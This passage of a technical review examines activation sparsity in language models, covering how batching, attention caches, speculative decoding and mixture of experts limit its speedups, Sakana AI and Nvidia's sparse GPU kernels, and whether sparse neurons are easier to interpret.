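Critical sparsity is measured mostly on multiple-choice questions, but the results from RoShift and the reasoning models show that a level that barely affects those scores can lower scores on written problems by several points. GSM8K is also easy for a 70B model, which solves over 90% of the problems when dense. A fairer test of whether larger models lose less reasoning ability would use problems they can only just solve, since the 7B reasoning model lost 1 point on GSM8K but 9 on GPQA Diamond.

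## Serving many requests at once: the Polar Sparsity measurements

Most of the speedups so far were measured on one request at a time, but commercial services rarely work this way. They batch tokens from many users' requests so that the GPU can load each weight once and use it for every token. One MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 352 MB of weights, all of which the GPU must read to process even a single user's token. When 32 users share that read, it averages 11 MB per token. The extra arithmetic takes little time because decoding is memory-bound. Shrestha and colleagues add that the largest models occupy several GPUs, which makes serving one request at a time prohibitively expensive.

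Batching removes much of what sparsity saves, because the GPU can skip loading a neuron's weights only if that neuron is inactive for every token in the batch.

### The union of active neurons

The union is the set of neurons that at least one token in the batch activates. Suppose each token activates a share p of the neurons, at random and independently of the other tokens. A neuron is inactive for one token with probability 1 − p, and for all B tokens with probability (1 − p)^B. The GPU therefore has to load this share of the neurons:

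union = 1 − (1 − p)^B

| Active per token | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 15% | 27% |
| 3% | 11% | 22% | 62% | 86% |
| 8% | 28% | 49% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

At 50% sparsity, the usual target for methods without retraining, a batch of four tokens already uses almost the whole layer. With 8% of neurons active, sparsity alone cuts weight loading per token by a factor of at most 12.5, and a batch of 32 alone cuts it by a factor of 32. Together they cut it by a factor of 34, far less than their product of 400, so a provider that already batches its requests gains almost nothing from adding sparsity.

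Real unions are smaller than the formula predicts, partly because some neurons are active much more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the neurons are each active for half of all tokens, and the rest are each active for 3.3%. The average is still 8%, but eight tokens together activate only 31% of the neurons instead of 49%, because they mostly share the frequently active ones. Tokens from the same text also tend to activate the same neurons.

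Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, measured both effects. They trained a 5.8-billion-parameter model with SiLU, then replaced SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and continued training with a penalty that raised sparsity to about 90%. The first column of results comes from the formula with 10% active, and the other two are their measurements:

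| Tokens processed together | Union if independent | Union for unrelated prompts | Union for consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 26.5% | 18.6% |
| 8 | 57% | 40.9% | 25.8% |

Eight unrelated prompts need about four times as many neurons as a single token does, and eight consecutive tokens need about two and a half times as many. The model's gate takes unusually little compute, so at 90% sparsity an MLP layer needs about 6 times less computation than a dense one. This factor falls to 3.2 for the eight consecutive tokens and 2.2 for the eight unrelated prompts, according to the paper's formula. Lomeli and colleagues timed their GPU code only at batch size 1, where the MLP layers ran 3.3 times faster, so the gains for batches are theoretical.

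In the Deja Vu experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that the union of active neurons grew more slowly than the batch. They took this as a sign that a few neurons account for most activations. That may well be true, but slower growth doesn't prove it, because random overlap has the same effect. If eight tokens each activated an independent, random 8% of the neurons, together they would need 49% of the neurons rather than 64%.

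### Which layers stay sparse in a batch

Shrestha and colleagues measured the union of active neurons in every layer of OPT-66B at different batch sizes. The early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, because each token activates under 1% of their neurons. The union grew steadily in deeper layers. The early-layer result is consistent with the formula, which predicts that if each token activates 0.5% of a layer's neurons, a batch of 64 tokens needs only 27% of them.

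To check whether the early layers stayed sparse because many of their neurons are dead, Shrestha and colleagues simulated a batch of 10,000 samples. The first layers became almost fully active. This is hard to reconcile with the many dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in the first half of OPT-66B, though the two studies may have covered different layers or model sizes.

Llama-2-7B models converted to ReLU did worse. A version with plain ReLU was sparse for single tokens but quickly lost its sparsity in batches, and its early layers were no better than its later ones. A ProSparse version was sparser in the deeper layers, but its sparsity varied a lot and also fell quickly. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the conversions involved too little training for stable patterns to form. But the share of neurons active for each token may be enough to explain the loss. Plain ReLU leaves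 about a third of Llama's neurons active, so by the formula four tokens would need about 80% of the layer. ProSparse leaves 11% active, so 32 tokens would need 98%.

Finding the active neurons also takes longer in a batch. Shrestha and colleagues' system, Polar Sparsity, uses predictors like Deja Vu's and selects enough neurons in each layer to include 99% of the active ones. Running the predictors alongside the attention layer, as Deja Vu does, saved only about 0.1 milliseconds, because a large batch already keeps the GPU busy. For OPT-66B with 64 requests, skipping half of the neurons saved 0.21 milliseconds per MLP layer. When more neurons were active, the predictor and the sparse layer together sometimes took longer than the dense layer.

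### The cost moves to attention

Batching does little to make attention more efficient. To process a new token, an attention layer reads stored vectors, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens in the same request. Each request has its own store of these vectors, called the KV cache, so the GPU can't read one cache for the whole batch. Doubling either the number of requests or their length doubles the amount of cache to read.

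OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 GB. According to Liu and colleagues, the cache for 32 requests of 1,920 tokens each fills the rest of the 640 GB on eight A100s. That cache is about 290 GB, or 9 GB per request. With one request, the GPUs read almost 40 times as much weight data as cache data. With 32, they read nearly as much cache data as weight data, so even a perfect method for skipping MLP neurons could speed up only part of the work.

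Polar Sparsity therefore also skips attention heads. A small predictor scores the heads for each request, and the GPU reads the cache only for the highest-scoring ones. Each request has its own cache, so requests in the same batch can use different heads without losing efficiency, and the saving is the same at any batch size. The system still computes new keys and values for every head, since later tokens may need them, and it keeps the first layer's attention dense because that layer matters most. In the same OPT-66B test with 64 requests, skipping half of the heads saved 1.4 milliseconds per attention layer, nearly seven times as much as skipping half of the neurons.

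These are the largest speedups over the dense models, with average scores on nine tasks:

| Model | What it skips | Tokens per request | Speedup | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | neurons and 50% of heads | 1,920 | 1.83× | 53.1 → 52.4 |
| OPT-66B | neurons and 70% of heads | 1,920 | 2.2× | 57.0 → 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% of heads | 3,968 | 1.85× | 60.8 → 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.5% of groups of heads | 8,192 | 1.51× | 72.4 → 71.2 |

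Shrestha and colleagues left the MLP layers of both Llama models dense, so these speedups come from attention alone. In Llama-3.1-70B, their method skips attention heads in groups because the heads in a group share their cache. For OPT-66B, the speedup over the dense model grew from 1.66 times with one request to 2.2 times with 64. Polar Sparsity was also up to twice as fast as a version with Deja Vu's kind of sparsity. If that twofold advantage occurred with 64 requests, the Deja Vu version was only about 1.1 times as fast as the dense model at that batch size.

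Sparsity also lowered the average accuracies in the table by 0.7 to 1.4 points, although Shrestha and colleagues describe average accuracy as within 1% of the dense models. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell from 41.8 to 35.6. None of the nine tasks requires a long written answer, so they could have missed losses in reasoning like those in the Sirius experiments.

### Sharing one selection across the batch: TEAL and SCAP

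A system can skip some weights that individual tokens in a batch would use. For TEAL, Liu and colleagues suggested averaging the size of each activation over the batch and dropping those with a low average. They tested this on a down matrix in Llama-2-7B that has about 60% sparsity when the whole model is at 50%. With four requests, they could drop 38% of the matrix's inputs for the same error. Keeping every input that any of four independent tokens needed would have left only 13% sparsity. Averaging allows more sparsity because it sometimes drops an activation that one token would have kept, though it also keeps some that most of the tokens could do without.

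As the batch grows, the averages become nearly constant, so the method ends up removing the same neurons for every request, which worked much worse in the Deja Vu experiments. The error in one matrix also doesn't reliably predict how a whole model will perform. TEAL's fixed cutoffs failed when Kim and colleagues used them with four requests.

Intel's SCAP has a similar weakness, in that its speedup shrinks as prompts get longer. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, put cutoffs on the inputs of the MLP matrices, much like TEAL. With a single request, SCAP made decoding with Mistral-7B 27% faster, compared with 18% for CATS at the same accuracy. The gain fell from 30% for prompts of 256 tokens to about 25% for 2,048 tokens, because attention took up more of the time.

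Chua and colleagues studied batching with the TurboSparse version of Mistral, in which about 90% of the neurons are inactive. They ran it with beam search, which extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The share of neurons that every candidate could skip fell steadily as the number of candidates grew. Candidates have the same prompt and often much of the same text, so requests from different users would probably have even fewer skippable neurons in common.

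One could also batch requests that activate similar neurons. Shrestha and colleagues mention a system called Herd that does this for batches of up to four requests. They doubt it would work in a busy service, which would have to find matching requests while users wait.

### Prefill and speculative decoding

During prefill, even a single request is a large batch of tokens. If each token activates a random 8% of the neurons, the tokens in a 100-token prompt together activate nearly all of them. Very sparse ReLU models are an exception, since about half of OPT-6.7B's neurons stayed inactive through 150 tokens. Chua and colleagues found that individual prompt tokens are about as sparse as generated ones, so most of the potential saving is lost if the GPU can skip only the neurons that are inactive for every token.

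Sparse prefill can also lower quality. Liu and colleagues found that applying TEAL's sparsity to the first few tokens of a text did much more damage than applying it to all the others. Later tokens attend disproportionately to these first tokens, so errors in the first tokens' keys and values affect everything that follows.

Speculative decoding turns generation into a small batch too, because the large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass. As *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026) explains, that pass also produces one token from the large model itself, so if the first m of k drafted tokens pass the check, the system gains m + 1 tokens. But the large model now has to load every neuron that any of the k drafted tokens activates, including those that fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a formula for how much sparsity still adds to ordinary speculative decoding:

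speedup = (ck + 1) / (ck + 1 − s)

Here c is the time taken to draft one token, as a fraction of the time for one pass of the large model, and s is the share of the large model that none of the drafted tokens uses. With c = 0.05, k = 8 drafted tokens and s = 0.5, the speedup is 1.4 / 0.9, or 1.56. As k grows, s shrinks and drafting takes up more of the total time, so the speedup falls.

Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated a speedup of 1.27 times for drafts of 16 tokens, compared with 1.20 times if the tokens had activated neurons at random. For drafts of 64 tokens, they estimated 1.14 times, compared with almost no speedup under random activation. Overlap between neighbouring tokens therefore matters more for longer drafts. They also tested the overlap directly by alternating between 16 tokens generated normally and 16 for which the model could use only the down-projection weights it had already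 loaded. Perplexity rose slightly, compared with a large rise when they chose the weights at random. But perplexity may hide damage to reasoning here, as it did in the Sirius experiments.

Speculative decoding and sparsity can work together for a single user because consecutive tokens activate many of the same neurons. In a busy service, batching and drafting both increase the number of tokens processed at once, so eight users with eight drafted tokens each make a batch of 64 tokens.

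### Why mixture of experts survives batching

Many large models use another form of sparsity, mixture of experts (MoE), and providers serve them in large batches. The union of active experts also grows with batch size. If a model runs two of its eight experts for each token and chooses them evenly, eight tokens need 90% of the experts on average. Liu and colleagues point out that MoE models benefit less than dense ones from small batches, because each added token may require another expert.

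MoE still saves arithmetic in large batches. In a model with 256 experts that runs 8 for each token, a batch of 1,024 tokens uses nearly all the experts, but each expert processes only 32 tokens on average. The GPU gathers each expert's tokens and multiplies them by its weights in an ordinary dense multiplication, the kind of operation GPUs run most efficiently. The total arithmetic is 1/32 of what running every expert for every token would take.

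Sparse neurons offer a similar saving in theory, but it is hard to achieve on a GPU. You et al. load every neuron that any of the tokens uses, then skip each token's unused neurons separately, which works on a CPU. A GPU does its fastest arithmetic on small blocks of numbers, and it can skip a block only if every number in it is zero. If a block covers 16 tokens and 16 neurons, and 8% of the activations are nonzero at random, the chance of that is 0.92²⁵⁶, or less than one in a billion. Cetin et al. have shown that special kernels can recover some of the saving.

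Experts are also easy to spread over many chips. With four experts on each of 64 chips, every chip loads only its own four, and the system sends each token to at most eight chips. An engineer could split individual neurons across chips as well, but a token's active neurons would usually be scattered over all the chips, so every token would have to go to every chip. Grouping neurons makes the model less flexible, because it has to run all the neurons in an expert or none. Chong You and colleagues note that developers have been moving towards more and smaller experts, and describe Spark Transformer as the extreme case, in which every neuron is its own expert.

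MoE can make neuron sparsity more useful, because each expert processes only part of the batch. If 32 tokens each use two of eight experts, an expert processes eight tokens on average. If each token activates 8% of the neurons, those eight tokens together need 49% of the expert's neurons, whereas all 32 would need 93% of the neurons in an ordinary layer. Lomeli and colleagues made the neurons in an MoE model's experts 89% sparse. The model's loss rose from 1.981 to 2.064, a larger increase than in their dense models. Running one expert per token instead of two gave a slightly higher loss of 2.073. They did not measure the speed of the sparse MoE model in batches.

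### Where batches stay small

Phones, laptops and desktop computers usually serve one person, so they decode with a batch size of 1 or close to it. The Spark Transformer paper describes desktop and mobile devices as a natural use for its model, and the TEAL paper describes devices with limited resources as a natural use for its method. These computers also have slower memory than a data centre, so skipping a weight saves more time. Google's use of statistical top-k in Gemma 3n fits this pattern. A cloud provider might also keep batches small for customers who will pay for faster responses, for example in coding tools, but it would lose much of the saving from batching.

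Phones sometimes run batches larger than 1 too, because some methods improve answers by generating several candidates in parallel and picking the best. *PowerInfer-2* reports that in one layer of the sparse model Bamboo-7B, the share of frequently active neurons rose from under 1% for a single sequence to about 75% for 32 sequences. The batch shrinks as candidates finish at different times, so PowerInfer-2 adjusts which neurons it treats as frequently active while the model is running.

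## L1-trained sparse models with GPU kernels for large batches: Sakana AI and NVIDIA

In a large batch, sparsity hardly reduces the number of weights the GPU has to load. But once thousands of tokens share each load, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a kernel that multiplied each token only by the weights of its active neurons would do less arithmetic at any batch size.

In March 2026, Cetin and colleagues at Nvidia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI published GPU kernels for sparse models with large batches, along with language models in which fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons are active for an average token. Their largest sparse model, with 2 billion parameters, processed text 20.5% faster than its dense counterpart and trained 21.9% faster. This is the strongest answer to the batching problem so far, but the speedup is small given that the models skip more than 99% of their MLP neurons.

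### Why GPUs run irregular sparsity slowly

A GPU has two kinds of arithmetic units. Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, including zeros. CUDA cores work on individual numbers, so they can skip zeros, but they are far slower. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 51 trillion operations per second on the CUDA cores of the H100 PCIe, the card used in these experiments, and about 756 trillion 16-bit operations on its Tensor Cores, about 15 times as many. *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023) gives a ratio of 16 for the older A100.

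A kernel that uses CUDA cores therefore has to skip about 93% of the multiplications just to break even. In practice it has to skip more, because it also needs time to record where the nonzero numbers are and to fetch weights from scattered places in memory. In a plain-language summary for the conference ICML, Cetin and colleagues say that such bookkeeping cancels out the theoretical savings of traditional methods. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that CUDA cores beat Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1% of the entries were nonzero. (In those models, most of the weights are zero as well as most of the activations.)

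Tensor Cores can skip zeros in one regular pattern, 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This at most doubles their speed, so a layer with 99% zeros gains no more from it than a layer with 50%. Qin (2026) reports in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, removed support for the pattern in 2026 because few people relied on it.

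### Training with an L1 penalty

Cetin and colleagues make an ordinary gated MLP sparse by using ReLU on the gate and adding an L1 penalty like ProSparse's to the training loss. The penalty is the average absolute activation over all layers, tokens and neurons, multiplied by a coefficient λ that stays constant from the first step of pretraining. The other training settings are the same as for the dense models. The models become sparse early in training, after about 1 billion tokens.

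With λ = 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter model activates 911 of its 5,632 neurons per layer, or 16.2%. The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", which understates the actual figure of 84%. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the value Cetin and colleagues recommend, 29 neurons are active, or 0.5%. At 10⁻⁴, the average falls below one neuron per layer.

The recommended penalty lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 46.4% to 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. At a penalty of 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy fell to 44.8%. The main text reports essentially no drop up to that penalty, but a table in the appendix shows this loss of 1.5 points, and an ungated version of the model lost 1.9 points at the same penalty. The recommended penalty is therefore close to the level at which accuracy drops noticeably.

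Even at the recommended value, the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297. Cetin and colleagues consider this negligible, but it is a 4% increase in perplexity. They also trained a dense model with SiLU, the activation function that most developers use, which reached a loss of 2.240 and an accuracy of 47.1%. Compared with that model, the sparse model's accuracy is 0.9 points lower and its perplexity is about 6% higher.

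### Packing the active neurons: TwELL

Suppose a layer with six neurons processes four tokens and the gate produces these values after ReLU:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token D | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

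ELLPACK, a standard format for sparse matrices, moves the nonzero values in each row to the left and stores the neuron's number beside each value. Token A's row becomes 0.7 (neuron 1), 0.2 (neuron 2), 1.1 (neuron 4). A program can then go through the list without reading any zeros.

Building that list is difficult because a GPU splits a large multiplication into rectangular tiles, and a separate group of threads computes each one. If one group handles neurons 1 to 3 and another handles neurons 4 to 6, the second group can't place 1.1 in token A's list until the first has counted its nonzero values. Either the groups have to wait for each other, or a second kernel has to read the whole matrix back from memory and pack it.

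TwELL, short for Tile-wise ELLPACK, avoids this by packing each tile separately:

| | Neurons 1 to 3: count | Values | Neurons 4 to 6: count | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2 | 0.7 (neuron 1), 0.2 (neuron 2) | 1 | 1.1 (neuron 4) |
| Token B | 1 | 0.9 (neuron 2) | 1 | 0.4 (neuron 5) |
| Token C | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Token D | 2 | 0.3 (neuron 2), 1.5 (neuron 3) | 2 | 0.6 (neuron 5), 0.8 (neuron 6) |

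Each group of threads can now pack its own results as soon as it computes them, before they leave the chip. In the real kernel, a tile covers 256 neurons and has 32 slots per token, one for the count of active neurons and 31 for the neurons themselves. Each neuron's slot holds a 16-bit value and a 16-bit neuron number, so the packed tile takes a quarter of the original space.

A tile with more than 31 active neurons would overflow. Cetin and colleagues put the chance of this at around 10⁻³⁴, but that can only be right for tokens with close to the average number of active neurons. Some tokens activate several hundred. If a token activated 400 neurons scattered at random, at least one of its 22 tiles would overflow about 2% of the time.

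With TwELL, the whole MLP layer takes two kernels:

1. The first uses Tensor Cores to compute the gate for every token and neuron, and stores the positive results in TwELL.
2. The second assigns 32 threads to each token. For each active neuron, they load its up weights uᵢ, compute uᵢ·x, multiply the result by the gate value, scale the neuron's down weights vᵢ by the product and add them to the output.

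For token D, the second kernel computes

y = 0.3 (u₂·x) v₂ + 1.5 (u₃·x) v₃ + 0.6 (u₅·x) v₅ + 0.8 (u₆·x) v₆

Doing the up and down projections together saves memory traffic because the kernel doesn't write the up projection's results to the GPU's main memory. Tokens in the same text also tend to activate the same neurons, so those neurons' weights are often still in the chip's cache.

The models have to be so sparse because the sparse kernels run on units that are 15 times slower than those the dense kernels use. By a rough calculation, with 24 of 5,632 neurons active, the up and down projections need 235 times fewer multiplications and should take about a sixteenth of the time. With 911 active, they need only 6 times fewer, and the sparse kernel should be slower than the dense one. Cetin and colleagues did find that their kernels slowed down the model trained without a penalty. Another of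 their models, with 108 neurons (1.9%) active, ran only 1.9% faster than the dense version.

These kernels therefore seem to break even at around 2% active neurons. Spark Transformer has 8% active, and the ProSparse and TurboSparse conversions have 10% or more. Cetin and colleagues suggest that such conversions could let existing models benefit from their kernels, but the conversions would first have to become several times sparser.

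### A second format for training

Training needs more memory than inference because the GPU has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass. Most of these activations are zero in a sparse model, so storing only the nonzero ones could save a lot of memory. ELLPACK can lose much of this saving because it makes every row as long as the longest one, and the most active token in a layer often has more than ten times as many active neurons as the average.

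For training, Cetin and colleagues therefore convert TwELL into a hybrid format. Tokens with up to 128 active neurons go into a compact matrix, where each takes about 0.5 KB instead of 11 KB. Tokens with more go into a dense backup matrix, which has room for one token in eight. CUDA cores process the compact rows and Tensor Cores process the dense ones. In their announcement, they say that 99% of tokens go into the compact matrix. If the backup overflows, the kernel drops the excess values and sets a flag so the training program can make more room and repeat the step.

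A model trained with top-k would not need this backup, because every row would have the same length.

Sparsity can save more arithmetic in training than in inference. A neuron whose gate is zero receives no gradient for that token, so the backward pass can skip it too. A gated MLP needs nine large matrix multiplications per training step, three in the forward pass and six in the backward pass, and only the gate multiplication in the forward pass has to stay dense.

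### Speed and accuracy at four sizes

Cetin and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse model at each of four sizes, on about 10 to 42 billion tokens of web text. Both versions use ReLU on the gate, and the sparse ones use the recommended penalty. The table shows how the sparse model compares with the dense one on H100 GPUs:

| Parameters | Accuracy, dense → sparse | Forward pass | Training speed | Peak training memory |
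|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% → 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% → 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% → 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% → 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The 2-billion-parameter model also used 17% less energy per token in the forward pass.

The sparse version of this model used more training memory than the dense version because it processed more tokens at a time. The dense version used less memory than the smaller dense model in the row above, so it must have processed fewer tokens at a time. Part of the 21.9% speedup therefore comes from processing more tokens at once. Sparsity freed the memory to do this, so the gain is real, but it isn't directly comparable with the 11.6% in the row above.

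The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, or from 0.69% to 0.43%. Cetin and colleagues conclude that larger models support sparsity better. However, their four models differ only in the amount of training data and the number of layers, which grows from 8 to 38. All four have 5,632 neurons per layer and token vectors of 2,048 numbers. Luo and colleagues found that deeper, narrower models are sparser, and that size made little difference when the ratio of width to depth stayed the same. A 20-billion-parameter model with an ordinary ratio may therefore be no sparser than these.

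### Why the gain is only a fifth

Based on the layer sizes, the up and down projections account for about 40% of the arithmetic in the largest model's forward pass. The gate, attention layers and final layer all stay dense, so if the up and down projections took no time, the model would be about 1.65 times as fast. In a model whose MLP layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, the limit would be about 2.1 times as fast.

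The measured speedup is well below 1.65, and more sparsity would not raise it that far. With the strongest penalties, the up and down projections took almost no time, yet the forward pass was at most 30% faster. One likely reason is that GPUs do this kind of work most efficiently, so the projections take up a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic. The gate kernel may also be slower than an ordinary dense one because it has to pack its results.

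The same kernels gave larger training speedups on the RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper card than the H100. This was because a dense multiplication took about 800 microseconds, compared with 400 on the H100, while two of the main sparse steps ran 1.3 and 2.1 times faster than on the H100. The method therefore helps most on GPUs with weak Tensor Cores, which are not the kind used in large data centres.

Still, sparsity looks like a better way to get this much speed than using a smaller model. The sparse 2-billion-parameter model scores 48.8%, while an equally fast dense model would score about 47.3%, based on interpolation between the dense models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sparsity, because the larger models also had more training data.

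### Busy tokens, quiet tokens and dead neurons

Cetin and colleagues ran about a million tokens through the sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model to see how activity varied across its 28 layers. The first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked around layer 6. Layers with fewer active neurons gained more speed (correlation −0.996). A few very active tokens hardly slowed a layer down, since the GPU processes many others at the same time.

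Fragments of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and pieces of contractions, such as "couldn", activated the fewest neurons. The text that follows these tokens is easy to predict. Words that carry more information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text. The result for early tokens fits Liu and colleagues' finding that sparsity does the most damage at the start of a text. The counts measure how much of the layer a token uses, not what any particular neuron responds to.

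Many neurons were never active. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for an entire training step of about 1 million tokens. At the recommended penalty, over 30% of the neurons were dead, and stronger penalties killed more. A dead neuron gets no gradient from the prediction loss, so it rarely recovers. They tried two remedies on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Active neurons | Accuracy | Loss | Forward pass |
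|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 | baseline |
| Constant penalty | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 | +17.9% |
| Penalty introduced late | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 | +1.9% |
| Constant penalty, dead neurons reset | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 | +19.1% |

In the third row, the model trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then λ rose to 15 times the recommended value over the next 5,000 steps. Almost no neurons died, but too many stayed active for the model to run much faster.

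Resetting worked better. After every step, the training program changes the gate weights w of each dead neuron to

0.9 w + 0.1 · (random noise)

where the noise has the same spread as the weights at the start of training. This almost eliminated dead neurons and kept the model just as sparse. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but the loss did not improve, so the higher accuracy may well be luck. It is odd that bringing back nearly a third of the neurons helps so little. Perhaps models this small, trained this briefly, don't need them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of whether sparse neurons are easier to interpret, also resets neurons that are almost never active, once every 1,000 steps.

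### How far the results carry over

Scores on these tasks depend too much on luck to show small losses. CommonsenseQA offers five answers per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and every model scored between 18% and 23%. Other scores moved by several points in either direction. For instance, sparsity lowered the ARC-Easy score by 3.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and raised it by 1.8 points at 1.5 billion. None of the seven tasks requires a written solution, and models of this size could solve few mathematics problems anyway.

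Qin's experiments suggest that this gap also matters for models trained to be sparse. Qin imposed the 2:4 pattern on the weights of a trained model and then retrained it. Perplexity recovered within 250 million tokens, but the GSM8K score stalled far below that of a model someone else had retrained 13 times as long on different data. Qin tested weight sparsity rather than activation sparsity, but the sparse models here start from a worse position, since even their perplexity is higher than that of the dense models.

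Cetin and colleagues timed forward passes over sequences of 2,048 tokens, which resembles prefill, but did not time decoding. Their models might decode quickly, because they are so sparse that 64 tokens activating neurons at random would together use only about a quarter of the layer. The GPU would still have to load the whole gate, and nobody seems to have measured the decoding speed.

Cetin and colleagues compared 16-bit models, but Tensor Cores run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. A dense 8-bit model would spend less time on the multiplications that sparsity avoids, so sparsity would save less time. Qin used an 8-bit baseline, and a model with 2:4 sparse weights ran prefill 27% faster than the dense version on an H100, with about the same GSM8K score. The models are different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it shows that 50% sparsity in a pattern the hardware supports can give at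 least as much speedup as 99% sparsity does with Cetin and colleagues' kernels.

No independent group appears to have replicated the speedups. The closest later work is *BitSparse*, from October 2026, which uses the zeros to save training memory and leaves the arithmetic dense. It stores one bit per activation to mark whether the value is zero, plus a list of the nonzero values. At 90% sparsity, this makes 16-bit activations about 6 times smaller without losing any information. *BitSparse* reports about 30% less memory per token for Nvidia's Nemotron-H, with a slowdown of no more than 1% at practical sequence lengths. It saves memory at any sparsity above about 6%, so unlike the Sakana and Nvidia kernels, it works for models trained without a sparsity penalty.

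## Whether sparse neurons are easier to interpret: the Sparse Transformer experiment

The sparse models from Sakana AI and Nvidia use 24 to 39 neurons per layer for an average token. A person could read through a list that short, but it would only help if each neuron stood for something recognisable. In small models that researchers trained to test this, strong sparsity made neurons much easier to describe, but its drawbacks were too large to justify for speed alone.

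### Scoring a neuron's description

Judging neurons by hand is slow, and people can find a pattern in almost any list of examples. Automated interpretability scoring gives the job to a language model and adds a test:

1. Collect the texts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the model only this description and some unseen texts, and ask which of them activate the neuron.
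4. Record the share of correct answers.

If half of the unseen texts activate the neuron, guessing scores 0.5. A neuron that responds only to mentions of loud noises should score close to 1, but one that responds to several unrelated things will often score lower, because the description misses some of them.

But a high score doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting neurons into simpler parts, gives three examples from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One neuron scored 0.64 and responds to both web styling and conversational prose. Another scored 0.79 and responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The third scored 0.93 and responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

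### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models have five layers and represent each token with 256 numbers. Their MLP layers have no gate:

y = W₂ · Topₖ( ReLU(W₁x) )

The Sparse Transformer experiment compared 35 versions of the model, all trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. The hidden layer ranged from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and k was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The main tests used a version with 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of them active for each token.

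GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from this model and from each of three dense ones. It then judged 20 unseen texts per neuron, half of which activated that neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
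| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini got about 17 of 20 answers right with the sparse model's descriptions and 12 with those of the dense model that had equal loss. Guessing would give 10. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons helped a little at most, since the two intervals overlap. Limiting the model to eight active neurons raised accuracy by another 0.2. The dense models also use ReLU, which sets some neurons to exactly zero, but this evidently wasn't enough to make their neurons readable.

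Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific pattern in every one. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, one to throwing, one to dizziness, and one to the moral at the end of a story. Weak activations sometimes fit the pattern less well. One neuron is most active at the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its peak it responds to words like "that" and "it" in ordinary sentences. The automated test hardly detects this, because it picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron.

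Children's stories contain fewer concepts than the web, which probably raised the sparse model's score. But the simpler stories can't explain the gap between the sparse model and the dense models, which saw the same stories. A bigger limitation is that only one of the sparse models has a published score, so nobody knows whether readability falls gradually or suddenly as more neurons become active.

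Readable neurons also make it possible to check other interpretability tools. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one MLP layer, with as many units as the layer has neurons and the same number active. A perfect autoencoder would recover the neurons' output vectors, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest match was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Neurons that are readable from the start would be better than either tool for understanding what a model computes.

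### Circuits with and without sparse training

A description of single neurons doesn't explain how they work together to produce a prediction. Interpretability researchers therefore look for circuits, small sets of neurons that are responsible for a particular output. *Sparse Transformer* gives the example of a prompt that begins "Jack was hungry" and ends with him looking for something to do. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina added neurons to the circuit one at a time, guided by their effect on this probability, and checked two ratios:

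faithfulness = P("eat") using only the circuit / P("eat") in the full model

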